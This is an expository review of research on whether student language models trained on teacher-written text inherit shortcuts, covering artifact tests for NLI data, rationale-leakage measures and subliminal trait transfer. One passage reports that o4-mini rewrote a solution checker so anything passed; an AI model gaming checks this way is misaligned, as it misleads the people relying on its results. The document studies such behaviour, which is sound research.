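# Do student models inherit the shortcuts in training data written by a teacher model?

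## How a student learns from a teacher's text, and where its shortcuts can come from

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and more expensive to run. Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A standard way to distill them uses only the teacher's text. The teacher answers a large set of questions, writing out its reasoning, called a rationale, before each answer, and the student trains on the resulting text.

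A student trained this way picks up whatever patterns the text contains, and some of them may have nothing to do with reasoning. If the teacher got right answers for the wrong reasons, the student may learn those reasons. It may also develop wrong reasons independently, and its behavior can look the same in both cases.

### Training on the teacher's text

Researchers first prompt the teacher with a few worked examples, each with a question, a rationale and an answer, followed by a new question. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a room 11 feet by 15 whose owner has 16 square feet of carpet and wants to know how much more to buy. The teacher follows the pattern of the worked examples and writes that area is length times width, so the floor measures 165 square feet, and 165 minus 16 leaves 149. The researchers store the question, the rationale and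 the answer, and repeat this for thousands of questions.

Most pipelines then apply a correctness filter. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method for mathematics, which is to sample rationales from the teacher and keep only those that end in the right answer. For programming tasks, the solution must pass a set of tests instead. Either way, the filter checks only the final result, so it keeps rationales that reach a right answer through muddled reasoning or a lucky guess.

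What survives goes into fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller and more specific set of data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, write the quantity that training reduces, the loss, as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid q,\, t_{<i})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $t_i$ is the $i$-th token of the rationale followed by the answer, and $t_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it. $P$ is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token adds about 0.11 to the loss if the student gives it probability 0.9, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training adjusts the student's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss.

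Every token in that sum has the same weight. The tokens in a stock opening phrase each count as much as those in the multiplication, so Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* that exact imitation of rationales can overemphasize their surface form. The formula also lets the student predict the final answer tokens from the rationale, the question, or both. If something in the question reveals the answer, the student can bring the loss on the answer close to zero without using the rationale.

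Several groups developed rationale distillation at nearly the same time, around 2022 and 2023. In the best-known result, from Hsieh and colleagues, a student with 770 million parameters beat a prompted teacher with 540 billion on one benchmark, using 80% of the available training data. The student learned to produce the label and the rationale as two separate tasks, with a prefix on the input indicating which one to do. The loss was $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rationale task. At test time the student could give the label without generating a rationale. Wang and colleagues objected that in such a set-up the rationale has, by design, no part in the decision, and they had their student write the rationale before the answer. Distilled reasoning models now also write the rationale first. Fang and colleagues cite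 DeepSeek-R1, whose smaller students learn from the teacher's intermediate steps as well as its solutions.

### Matching probabilities instead

The older form of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set it out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A teacher that classifies pictures gives a probability to every label, and Fang and colleagues illustrate what this adds with a picture of a cat: the teacher might give 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. The bare label "cat" carries none of the information about foxes. A setting called the temperature flattens the probabilities so that the small ones count for more. At a temperature of 2 the same four numbers become roughly 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08. The student then trains on

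$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_S(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_k p_T(k \mid x)\,\log \frac{p_T(k \mid x)}{p_S(k \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct label, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ the probabilities of teacher and student. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they come apart. For a language model the same comparison takes place at each token.

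Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, linked the two forms in work on machine translation. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's probabilities over every possible output sentence, but there are too many sentences to sum over. So they used a search to approximate the teacher's most probable sentence and trained the student on the result with the ordinary next-token loss. This approximation is drastic, since on German-to-English translation the output of their simplest search held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability.

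Matching a teacher's probabilities exposes a student to the teacher's shortcuts more directly than training on its text does. Suppose the right answer to two questions is "no", and the teacher gives "no" a probability of 0.95 when the question contains the word "only" and 0.70 when it does not. A student that matches probabilities is trained on that difference, while a student that trains on the teacher's most probable text gets "no" both times. The second student can pick up the teacher's leaning only from the wording of the rationales or from which questions the teacher gets wrong, and the correctness filter removes the wrong answers.

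### Shortcuts and artifacts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. Shape and position predict the label equally well, so nothing in training corrects the network when it learns to use position. It scores well on new pictures with the same layout but does no better than guessing when the shapes appear elsewhere.

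In an invented example, 50 of 100 training questions have the answer "yes" and 50 have the answer "no". The people who wrote them often used "only" to make a statement false, so the word appears in 45 of the "no" questions and 5 of the "yes" questions. A model that answers "no" whenever it sees "only", and "yes" otherwise, gets 45 + 45 = 90 questions right. On 100 test questions where "only" appears in 25 of the 50 "no" questions and 25 of the 50 "yes" questions, the same model gets 25 + 25 = 50 right, the same as random guessing would get on average.

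The uneven spread of "only" is an artifact, a regularity left in a dataset by the way people or programs made it. The model's rule is the shortcut that exploits it. The second set of questions is an out-of-distribution test, one in which the incidental regularities of the training data no longer hold. A random tenth of the original questions, held back from training, would not do the job, because "only" would predict "no" there as well and the model would again score about 90%. (One can also look for the artifact directly, by checking whether part of a question is enough to predict its answer.)

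Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, call the difference between the two scores the spurious gap, which is 40 points in the invented case. Real models seldom follow a shortcut all the time. If a student follows the word on a share $s$ of the questions and solves the others correctly, it scores $1 - 0.1s$ on questions like the training ones and $1 - 0.5s$ on the test. The gap is then $0.4s$, so a gap of 20 points would mean that the student follows the word half the time. With real data this inference is less certain, because the out-of-distribution questions may simply be harder.

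### Four places a shortcut can come from

The simplest way for a shortcut to enter the training data is for the teacher to take it openly. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini write solutions to an arithmetic puzzle that came with a program for checking them. When the model could not find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the program so that anything passed. Following common practice, the researchers kept every solution that passed. About 1.2% of the 15,599 examples they kept were cheats, which a patient reader of the data could have found.

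In other cases the shortcut comes from how the text was generated. When a teacher fails to solve a problem, a common remedy is to show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. This is called answer-shown generation. In answer-blind generation, the teacher sees only the problem. A teacher that has seen the answer tends to rationalize it instead of deriving it, and often states it near the start. The same teacher does this less when it has to solve the problem itself, so the prompt is responsible for the difference. Lee and colleagues found that students trained on such rationales do worse at mathematics, even though every rationale had passed the correctness filter.

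The student can also find a shortcut in the questions. Wang and colleagues argue that a student often uses correlations in the dataset to predict the answer from the question, and treats the rationale as a separate piece of writing. In the earlier example of the word "only", a flawless teacher would not remove the shortcut, because people wrote the questions and the teacher just answers them. The teacher's correct answers make the shortcut worth learning because they keep the rule right in 90 out of 100 cases, whereas random errors would have weakened it.

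A student may also pick up a behaviour from text that shows no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for testing this, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any output that contains anything else. A student fine-tuned on the numbers, without seeing the system prompt, sometimes names the cat when asked for its favourite animal. The effect depends on the settings of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on while the model's original weights stay fixed. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappears when all the weights are trained. A fondness for cats is also not a shortcut, and the result does not show whether a student can learn a rule for answering questions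 in the same way. Still, finding no sign of a behaviour in the training data does not prove that the student learned none of it.

### When "inheritance" is the right word

If a teacher and its student both rely on "only", the student may have inherited the habit from the teacher, or both models may have learned it separately from an artifact in the same dataset. Changing the teacher while holding everything else fixed can distinguish these explanations. In the strict sense, a student inherits a behaviour if it shows the behaviour when trained on one teacher's data but not when trained on matched data from a teacher without that behaviour.

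Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, built an unusually clean version of this control, with models that take both pictures and text. They made two teachers from one base model. One trained on 2,000 pairs of animal pictures and always had to choose the target animal, a panda for instance. The control teacher trained on the same pairs but had to choose the panda in exactly half of them. Both teachers then did an unrelated task, counting shapes in an image and writing eight numbers from a range that depended on the count. The researchers kept an image only if both teachers had given a valid output for it, so the two sets of training data had the same images and prompts and differed only in the numbers. Two fresh copies of the base model, $S_T$ and $S_C$, trained on one set each, and the measure of transfer was

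$$\Delta = R(S_T) - R(S_C)$$

where $R$ is the percentage of test items on which a student picks the target out of six animals. In the strongest case the student of the panda-preferring teacher picked the panda 40.42% of the time and the control student 30.50%, a difference of 9.92 points with a 95% confidence interval from 7.83 to 12.08. Chance would give 16.7%. Without the control student, one might have credited the teacher with almost 24 points, when more than half of that turned up in a student that had never met the biased teacher's data.

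The same pairing of a biased teacher with a control teacher can be used for rationales, but matching the data means keeping only the questions that both teachers answer correctly. This excludes the items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The comparison therefore tests whether a student learns the shortcut from correct examples, which are most of what it sees anyway when the training data is filtered for correctness. Researchers also have to check that the biased teacher has the bias and the control teacher lacks it, as Hatami and colleagues did by applying $R$ to the teachers.

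Sometimes there is no otherwise identical teacher without the shortcut to compare against. Khalifa and colleagues instead varied the data from one teacher. They fixed the training set at 2,000 examples and replaced clean solutions with cheating ones until the cheats made up 5, 10 or 20%. This ties the student's behaviour to the cheating examples and rules out the amount of data as the cause. Testing for a shortcut that the procedure creates requires changing the prompt while keeping the teacher the same. Lee and colleagues did this with a single model, set of problems, filter and training recipe. The rationales written without seeing the answer were longer, so they also ran a comparison with those rationales cut to the length of the others.

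Cheng and colleagues compared students with their teachers and with models of the same size trained on the dataset alone. Their students learned by matching probabilities, so the numbers may not hold for students trained on text. The students generally relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did, which copying alone would not explain. Compared with the models trained without a teacher, the students scored higher on ordinary test items and almost the same on out-of-distribution items. The spurious gap between the two scores therefore widened even though the students had got no worse at the harder items, so reporting the gap without both scores can mislead.

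Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, tried to trace a student's behaviour to its source after training. They took sentences a distilled student had written and computed how probable each one was under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. Some sentences were much more probable under the teacher than under the original student. Many others were about equally probable under both, and distillation had only made them more frequent. A good deal of what a distilled student does was therefore available to it before distillation. The method is useful when retraining is too expensive, but it cannot show what the student would have written if a different teacher had trained it, and any claim that the student inherited a behaviour depends on that comparison.

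A single pair of students provides weak evidence in any of these designs. Nief and colleagues found that the strength of transfer depended much more on the random seed used to generate the teacher's data than on the seed used in training, and they ran most of their experiments with six separately generated datasets.

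## Tests for artifacts, applied to text written by language models

Researchers can test training text for artifacts before training a student on it. Most of the methods come from work on natural language inference (NLI), where each example pairs a premise sentence with a hypothesis sentence. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "neutral" if it might be true, and "contradiction" if it cannot be. For the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", the hypothesis "There are two women outdoors" is an entailment and "There are two women in the living room" is a contradiction.

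NLI suits tests for artifacts because the hypothesis should not reveal the label without the premise. For example, "There are two women outdoors" would be a contradiction if the premise described an empty beach. So if a classifier that never sees the premise (a partial-input baseline) does much better than guessing, the wording of the hypotheses must be correlated with the labels.

### Artifacts in text written by people

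Bowman and colleagues built SNLI, the best-known NLI dataset, in 2015. They showed crowd workers the captions of photographs and asked for three new sentences per caption, one for each label, which produced about 550,000 pairs. In 2018 two groups independently trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues used an off-the-shelf classifier that looks only at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test labels right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues reached 69.0% with a neural network. They repeated the experiment on nine other datasets and did better than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten.

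The baseline is simple to write down. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives it as

$$z = g(h), \qquad \hat p = \operatorname{softmax}(Uz + c)$$

where $g$ is a pre-trained language model that turns the hypothesis $h$ into a list of numbers $z$, and $U$ and $c$ are parameters that training adjusts. The softmax function turns three scores, one per label, into probabilities that add up to one. The premise appears nowhere in the formula. Researchers still run this check on SNLI: Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, got 61.6% from a small model that saw only hypotheses and 89.4% from the same model with both sentences.

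Gururangan and colleagues traced the clues to the crowd workers' habits. To write an entailment quickly, a worker could swap a specific word for a general one, such as "dog" for "animal". For a neutral sentence, the worker could add a reason or purpose that the caption did not mention. Workers often wrote contradictions by using a negation or by saying that the people in the caption were asleep, which rules out any activity. "Cat" probably became a sign of contradiction because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral.

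Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. The guidelines for workers included an example about two dogs running through a field. Its entailment was "There are animals outdoors", its neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick", and its contradiction put the pets on a couch. "Outdoors" and "animal" were among the strongest signs of entailment in the finished dataset.

The same group measured how much full NLI models gained from these artifacts by splitting the test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled each item correctly. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The group concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. That is plausible, though the items the classifier got wrong may also be harder in other ways.

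A high hypothesis-only score does not always indicate an artifact either. One dataset that Poliak and colleagues examined includes hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can label these correctly without a premise. So after running the baseline, one still has to find out what the classifier relied on.

### Give-away words

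The usual way to do this is to count words. For a word $w$ and a label $l$,

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

is the share of the word's appearances that carry the label. A share close to 1 makes the word a give-away, but the share alone is a poor guide, because a word that appears twice, both times in a contradiction, scores a perfect 1.00. Poliak and colleagues dealt with this by dropping words with fewer than five appearances and sorting the rest by frequency. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the arbitrary cut-off with a statistical test:

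$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of times the word appears, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word carried no information, which is 1/3 for SNLI's three equally common labels. The statistic $z$, which is unrelated to the $z$ in the baseline, measures how many standard errors the observed share lies above the expected one. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of uninformative words could flag hundreds of them. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided the 1% by 28,000, which sets the threshold at a $z$ of roughly 5.

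Two words show how the test behaves, one overused by people and one by OpenAI's GPT-4. Their counts come from *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), in which language models wrote new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. For each give-away word, the paper lists a frequency and the share of the word's appearances that have a given label. The frequency is the word's total count, so it can serve as $n$. For example, "consuming" has a share of 0.80 and a frequency of 10, which fits 8 appearances with the label out of 10. If the 10 counted only appearances with the label, the total would have to be 12.5, which is not a whole number.

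In the human-written sentences, "Nobody" appears 592 times, with a share of 0.93 in contradictions:

$$z = \frac{0.93 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.222/592}} \approx 31$$

In GPT-4's sentences for the same premises, "swimming" appears 16,281 times, with a share of 0.92 in contradictions:

$$z = \frac{0.92 - 0.333}{\sqrt{0.222/16{,}281}} \approx 159$$

The shares are almost the same, so the difference comes entirely from how often each word appears. "Swimming" appears in about 15,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, a third of the total, while "nobody" appears in just over 1% of the human-written ones. A student would therefore gain far more from learning to answer "contradiction" whenever it saw "swimming" in GPT-4's data than from doing the same with "nobody" in the human data.

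In large datasets, the test can flag regularities that are very weak. Because $z$ grows with the square root of $n$, a word that appears 16,281 times passes the test with a share of 35.2%, barely above the 33.3% expected by chance. A large $z$ therefore establishes that a regularity exists, but judging whether a student would gain much from it also requires the share.

When we set $p_0$ to 1/3, we also assume that no single feature, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. Gardner and colleagues call a task with this property a competency problem, and they argue that all language understanding should count as one. In film reviews, for example, "amazing" goes with praise, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a complaint and would not judge a review by that word. One can object that the meaning of "amazing" is part of what a reader should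 understand. The assumption is easier to accept for NLI, since "swimming" has no bearing on whether two sentences contradict each other.

They also worked out how an artifact arises from a writer's bias. In the two-label version, a writer draws examples from an unbiased source and looks for a certain word. If the word comes with label 0, the writer throws the example away with probability $r$ and draws another. Half of the examples with the word have label 1, and all of these stay. The other half have label 0, and only a fraction $1-r$ of those stay. So the share of label 1 among the kept examples is

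$$\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

which is 0.5 for an unbiased writer and approaches 1 as $r$ does. With three labels the same reasoning gives $1/(3-2r)$, and a share of 0.92 corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.96.

The result does not depend on the size of the dataset. Collecting more examples from the same writer does not change the share and only reduces the noise around it, so artifacts are easier to detect in larger datasets. Adding writers helps if their biases are unrelated and partly cancel. Distillation usually replaces many writers with one teacher, and generating more text from that teacher adds more examples with the same biases.

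### Language models with the crowd workers' instructions

Proebsting and Poliak tested this directly by replacing the crowd workers with language models. They gave each model SNLI's original instructions, changed slightly to make the output easy for a program to read, and had it write an entailment, a neutral sentence and a contradiction for every premise. This produced 133,629 training pairs and 6,525 evaluation pairs per model. The models were GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Proebsting and Poliak also tried PaLM 2 but dropped it because they agreed with only 77% of its labels in a sample of 300.

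They checked the other models' labels in the same way and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's, 89.7% of Llama 2's and 83.7% of Mistral's, compared with 92.7% for the human-written pairs. GPT-4's data was about as accurate as the human-written data. They also compared each generated sentence with the human-written one for the same premise and label, and found that only about a fifth of the combined vocabulary overlapped, so the models were not reproducing SNLI from memory.

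Next they trained hypothesis-only classifiers by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, an earlier version of the study, give the accuracy for every pairing of training and test data, in percent:

| Hypotheses used for training | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
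|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (people) | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

When trained and tested on data from the same source, the classifier scored between 86 and 96% on sentences from language models and 72% on sentences from people. Of the three models, GPT-4 had the most accurate labels and also the strongest artifacts. Filtering out incorrect labels would not have removed these artifacts, because examples that contain them can be correctly labeled. "Two women are swimming in a pool" does contradict a premise about two women hiking, but GPT-4 chose this way of contradicting a premise so often that the phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times.

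The artifacts were also much cruder than those in the human-written data. The researchers trained simpler classifiers on only the most informative words in each dataset. With ten words, these classifiers got more than 60% right on each language model's data, but on SNLI they were barely better than always giving the most common label.

Some of the give-away words came from the prompt. Llama 2 used "Someone" 4,092 times, always in neutral sentences, and the word appears in the prompt's example of a neutral sentence. Mistral often began entailments with "There", which appears 16,707 times, 99% of them in entailments. Its contradictions often described people sitting on things, like the pets on the couch in SNLI's guidelines. The instructions that influenced the crowd workers also influenced the models, apparently more strongly. "Swimming" does not come from the prompt and seems to come from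 GPT-4 itself. Each model was given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the artifacts arose from the writing, not from a shortcut the teacher used to predict labels.

The off-diagonal numbers in the table show that a classifier trained on one model's sentences did well above chance on the others'. The models therefore share some patterns, so using a different model as the control teacher does not guarantee a clean control. The word "outdoors", for example, predicts entailment in all three datasets. The classifier trained on human sentences did even better on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on new human ones (72%). GPT-4 may have picked up the crowd workers' patterns and applied them more consistently. The shared instructions and exposure to SNLI in pre-training could each explain part of this, but the experiment used only one prompt and cannot separate the two.

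The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. SNLI's workers could ask questions and had instructions not to reuse the same sentence. The language models received one premise at a time, with no record of the thousands of times they had already written about swimming. Including earlier output in the prompt might have reduced the repetition. All three models also date from 2023, and newer models may repeat themselves less. Anyone who generates data with a newer model should rerun the baseline instead of relying on these percentages. The baseline requires one short training run of a small classifier.

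Román Jaimes used a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, to cancel known artifacts. He took SNLI pairs whose hypothesis contained a suspicious two-word phrase and had the model change the premise just enough to change the label. For example, "The boys are outside" was no longer an entailment after the model changed the premise to put their trampoline inside. The same hypothesis now appears under two labels, so the phrase predicts neither. After training on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary ones, a classifier got both versions right for 81.0% of pairs, up from 63.5%, and its accuracy on ordinary SNLI stayed at 88.4%. However, this method balances only the hypotheses. All of gpt-5-mini's own wording is in the premises, so the appropriate check for new artifacts is a classifier that sees only the premise.

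### Rationales ought to predict the answer

The partial-input baseline does not work for rationales, because a good rationale leads to the answer, whereas a hypothesis should be uninformative without its premise. In the carpet problem, a reader could give the answer after seeing only "165 minus 16 leaves 149" or only "the answer is 149". A classifier that reads rationales alone would score perfectly on both. A test for rationales needs to distinguish those that support the answer, by supplying facts or steps that make it more credible, from those that merely leak it.

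Human-written rationales often add useful knowledge and give away the answer at the same time. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, compared two collections that explain answers to the same multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They classified 1,221 rationales from the older collection, CoS-E, by hand and found that 45% gave away the answer without adding any background knowledge. For example, the rationale for a question about where to find a cheap book was "discount shop retail shop". In a sample from the newer collection, ECQA, 86% of rationales added useful knowledge, compared with 30% for CoS-E. But the ECQA rationales also leaked more. People who saw only the rationale and the options could pick the right answer 78% of the time for ECQA and 43% for CoS-E. Every ECQA rationale explained the correct option first, so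 the order alone could give it away.

Several measures are meant to separate support from leakage. They all start by comparing a model that predicts the answer $y$ from the question $x$ with one that predicts it from both the question and the rationale $r$. The difference between the two is the rationale's contribution. The difference in accuracy at predicting the correct answer is called RQ, for rationale quality. A rationale that states the answer gets the top RQ score.

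Hase and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020 called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). As *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) describes it, LAS sorts the examples into two groups by whether a model can predict the answer from the rationale alone, then averages the two groups' accuracy gains with equal weight. Suppose that 90 of 100 rationales leak and raise accuracy by 60 points, while the other 10 raise it by 10. The plain average is 55 points and LAS is 35. Equal weighting keeps the leaking examples from dominating, but it makes the score depend heavily on ten examples. If every rationale leaks, one group is empty and LAS is undefined. This is the normal case in distillation, because the rationales usually end in the answer.

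Chen and colleagues took another approach with their own measure, REV. They compare each rationale with a vacuous one, $b$, that just turns the question and the answer into a statement. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", $b$ is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is

$$\text{REV} = \log \frac{p(y \mid r, b)}{p'(y \mid b)}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities from two separately trained models. A rationale that only repeats $b$ scores about zero, and one that points away from the answer scores below zero. On ECQA this worked as intended, and the vacuous rationales got a low REV score while LAS and RQ rated them highly. A rationale for a wrong answer can still earn a positive score if it supports that answer with something new, so REV does not measure correctness.

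Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *RORA* that REV fails when $b$ determines the answer. This happens with yes-or-no questions, where a model that sees only $b$ has nothing left to work out, so $p'(y \mid b)$ is already close to 1 and even a good rationale can't add much. With a multiple-choice question, the model still has to work out which words in $b$ are the answer.

Their alternative, RORA, tries to remove the leak and score what remains. First, a very small classifier learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and a standard attribution method identifies the words on which it relies. The reasoning behind this choice is that a tiny model cannot follow an argument, so whatever it uses is probably a leak. A second model then rewrites just those words once for every possible answer, which for a yes-or-no question produces a "yes" version and a "no" version of each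 rationale. Finally, an evaluation model trains on all the versions together, always with the correct answer as its target. A penalty discourages it from relying on any feature that works in one version and not in another. The score is the average of

$$\log p_\Phi(y \mid x, r) - \log p_\Theta(y \mid x)$$

over the test set, where $\Phi$ is the evaluation model and $\Theta$ is a model that sees only the question.

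Jiang and colleagues tried it on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written rationale for that question lists the facts: Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. They compared this rationale with three versions that leak the answer.

| Rationale | RORA | RORA without the leak removal | REV | LAS | RQ |
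|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | 0.115 | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| The facts, then "The answer is True" | 0.119 | 0.673 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 |
| The question turned into a statement | 0.043 | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.038 | 0.673 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 |

RORA is the only measure that gives the facts nearly the same score with and without the leak and ranks both above the empty rationales. The column without leak removal is perhaps more interesting for distillation, because its evaluation model learns to predict the answer from the question and the rationale, much as a student learns the answer tokens that follow a rationale. The score of 0.673 is close to $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the most that a rationale can add for a model that would otherwise guess between yes and no. The model had learned to copy the stated answer, and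 adding the facts made no difference.

RORA ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as human judges did: GPT-4 (0.283), GPT-3.5 (0.253), Llama 2 (0.100) and Flan-T5, a much smaller model from Google (0.061). REV ranked Flan-T5 first. For individual rationales, RORA's correlation with the human judgments was only 0.36, so it is better suited to comparing whole datasets than to filtering single examples. Because RORA relies on a small classifier to find leaks, it misses artifacts too subtle for that classifier and could remove some words from a simple but sound argument. It does not measure whether a rationale is true, or how strongly an answer in the teacher's prompt influenced the wording.

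### Whether a model uses the cue

Finding an artifact in the data does not show that a student uses it. Proebsting and Poliak acknowledge this and cite a 2022 study by Srikanth and Rudinger, who found that NLI models can do well without the premise but in practice still take it into account. Gardner and colleagues tested whether artifacts affected a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest, and gave the model each word as its whole input. The high-$z$ words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 points more than the low-$z$ words for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. This suggests that the model had learned these associations between words and labels, although the researchers concede that it may treat a word differently within a sentence.

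A more realistic check is to remove the suspected cue from a real example, keep the correct label the same, and see whether the model's prediction changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One such line checks whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not", "never" or a similar word. A statistical filter keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the pattern, the code confirms that it is gone, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B checks that the correct label still holds. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept their label. A pattern counts as exploited if removing it lowers the tested model's probability for the associated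 label by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

They applied this to MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI that was also written by people but has more varied text. The search narrowed 625 candidate patterns to ten. BERT exploited nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pre-training, exploited six. The largest effect came from word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which no hypothesis-only baseline can detect because it involves both sentences. When the two shared more than two words, removing the overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 15 points. Removing negations lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points.

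The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label was "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Neither model met the criteria for exploiting it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model will use it. That is true in general, but this example is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern caused an average drop of 7.4 points, larger than the drop for two patterns that BERT did exploit. The pattern occurs in about 1% of contradictions, or fewer than 20 of the 5,000 pairs in their sample, so the test may have had too few examples to reach significance.

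The comparison between the two models is more convincing. Both trained on the same data, but three of the contradiction patterns shifted BERT's predictions while having almost no effect on RoBERTa's in any of the three training runs. Which artifacts become shortcuts therefore depends on the student as well as the text, so a result for one student may not hold for another.

The method also returned a negative result on film reviews, where words such as "bad" and "superb" predicted the label but removing them left BERT's predictions almost unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava see this as correct behaviour, because such words express what the task measures. But the result was almost unavoidable, because an edit that removes "bad" and keeps the review negative has to express the criticism some other way. A model that judges reviews by their vocabulary would react to the new negative word just as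 it did to the old one. The edits can also only test patterns that fit in a line of code, and one edit may remove several patterns, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of each.

For a student trained on GPT-4's version of SNLI, such a check could replace "swimming" with another activity that the premise rules out, and measure whether the student's confidence in the contradiction label fell. If it did, the student uses the word as a cue. Showing that this shortcut came from GPT-4 would also require a control teacher. Llama 2 or Mistral might work, since "swimming" is not among the leading give-aways for either. Neither would work for "outdoors", which is a give-away for both of them as well as for GPT-4.

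## Students of teachers whose biases were measured first

Cheng and colleagues trained students to match their teachers' output probabilities and tested both teachers and students for shortcuts on a large scale. They used two families of language models, BERT and T5, and two families of image models, ResNet and ViT, each in five sizes. The BERT models range from two layers to 24. They trained the models with ordinary training and with eight methods designed to keep shortcuts out. One of these methods first trains a classifier that sees only the hypothesis, then uses that classifier's confidence to adjust the main model's, so that the main model gains less from labels that can be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

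Each task came with a known shortcut and a test on which the shortcut fails:

| Task | Shortcut | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | Shared words, negations | HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words mislead |
| QQP: do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | Shared words | PAWS, a set of pairs made by scrambling words |
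| CelebA: is the person in the photograph blond? | The person's gender | The group with the lowest accuracy |
| Waterbirds: is this a water bird or a land bird? | The background | The group with the lowest accuracy |

In the two image tasks, a group is a combination of label and shortcut, such as land birds in front of water.

### Teacher against student, and with against without a teacher

On average, students scored 5.1 points lower than their teachers on ordinary test items and 7.3 points lower on out-of-distribution items. These drops would widen the spurious gap by only 2.2 points, but the paper reports a difference of 12.7, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

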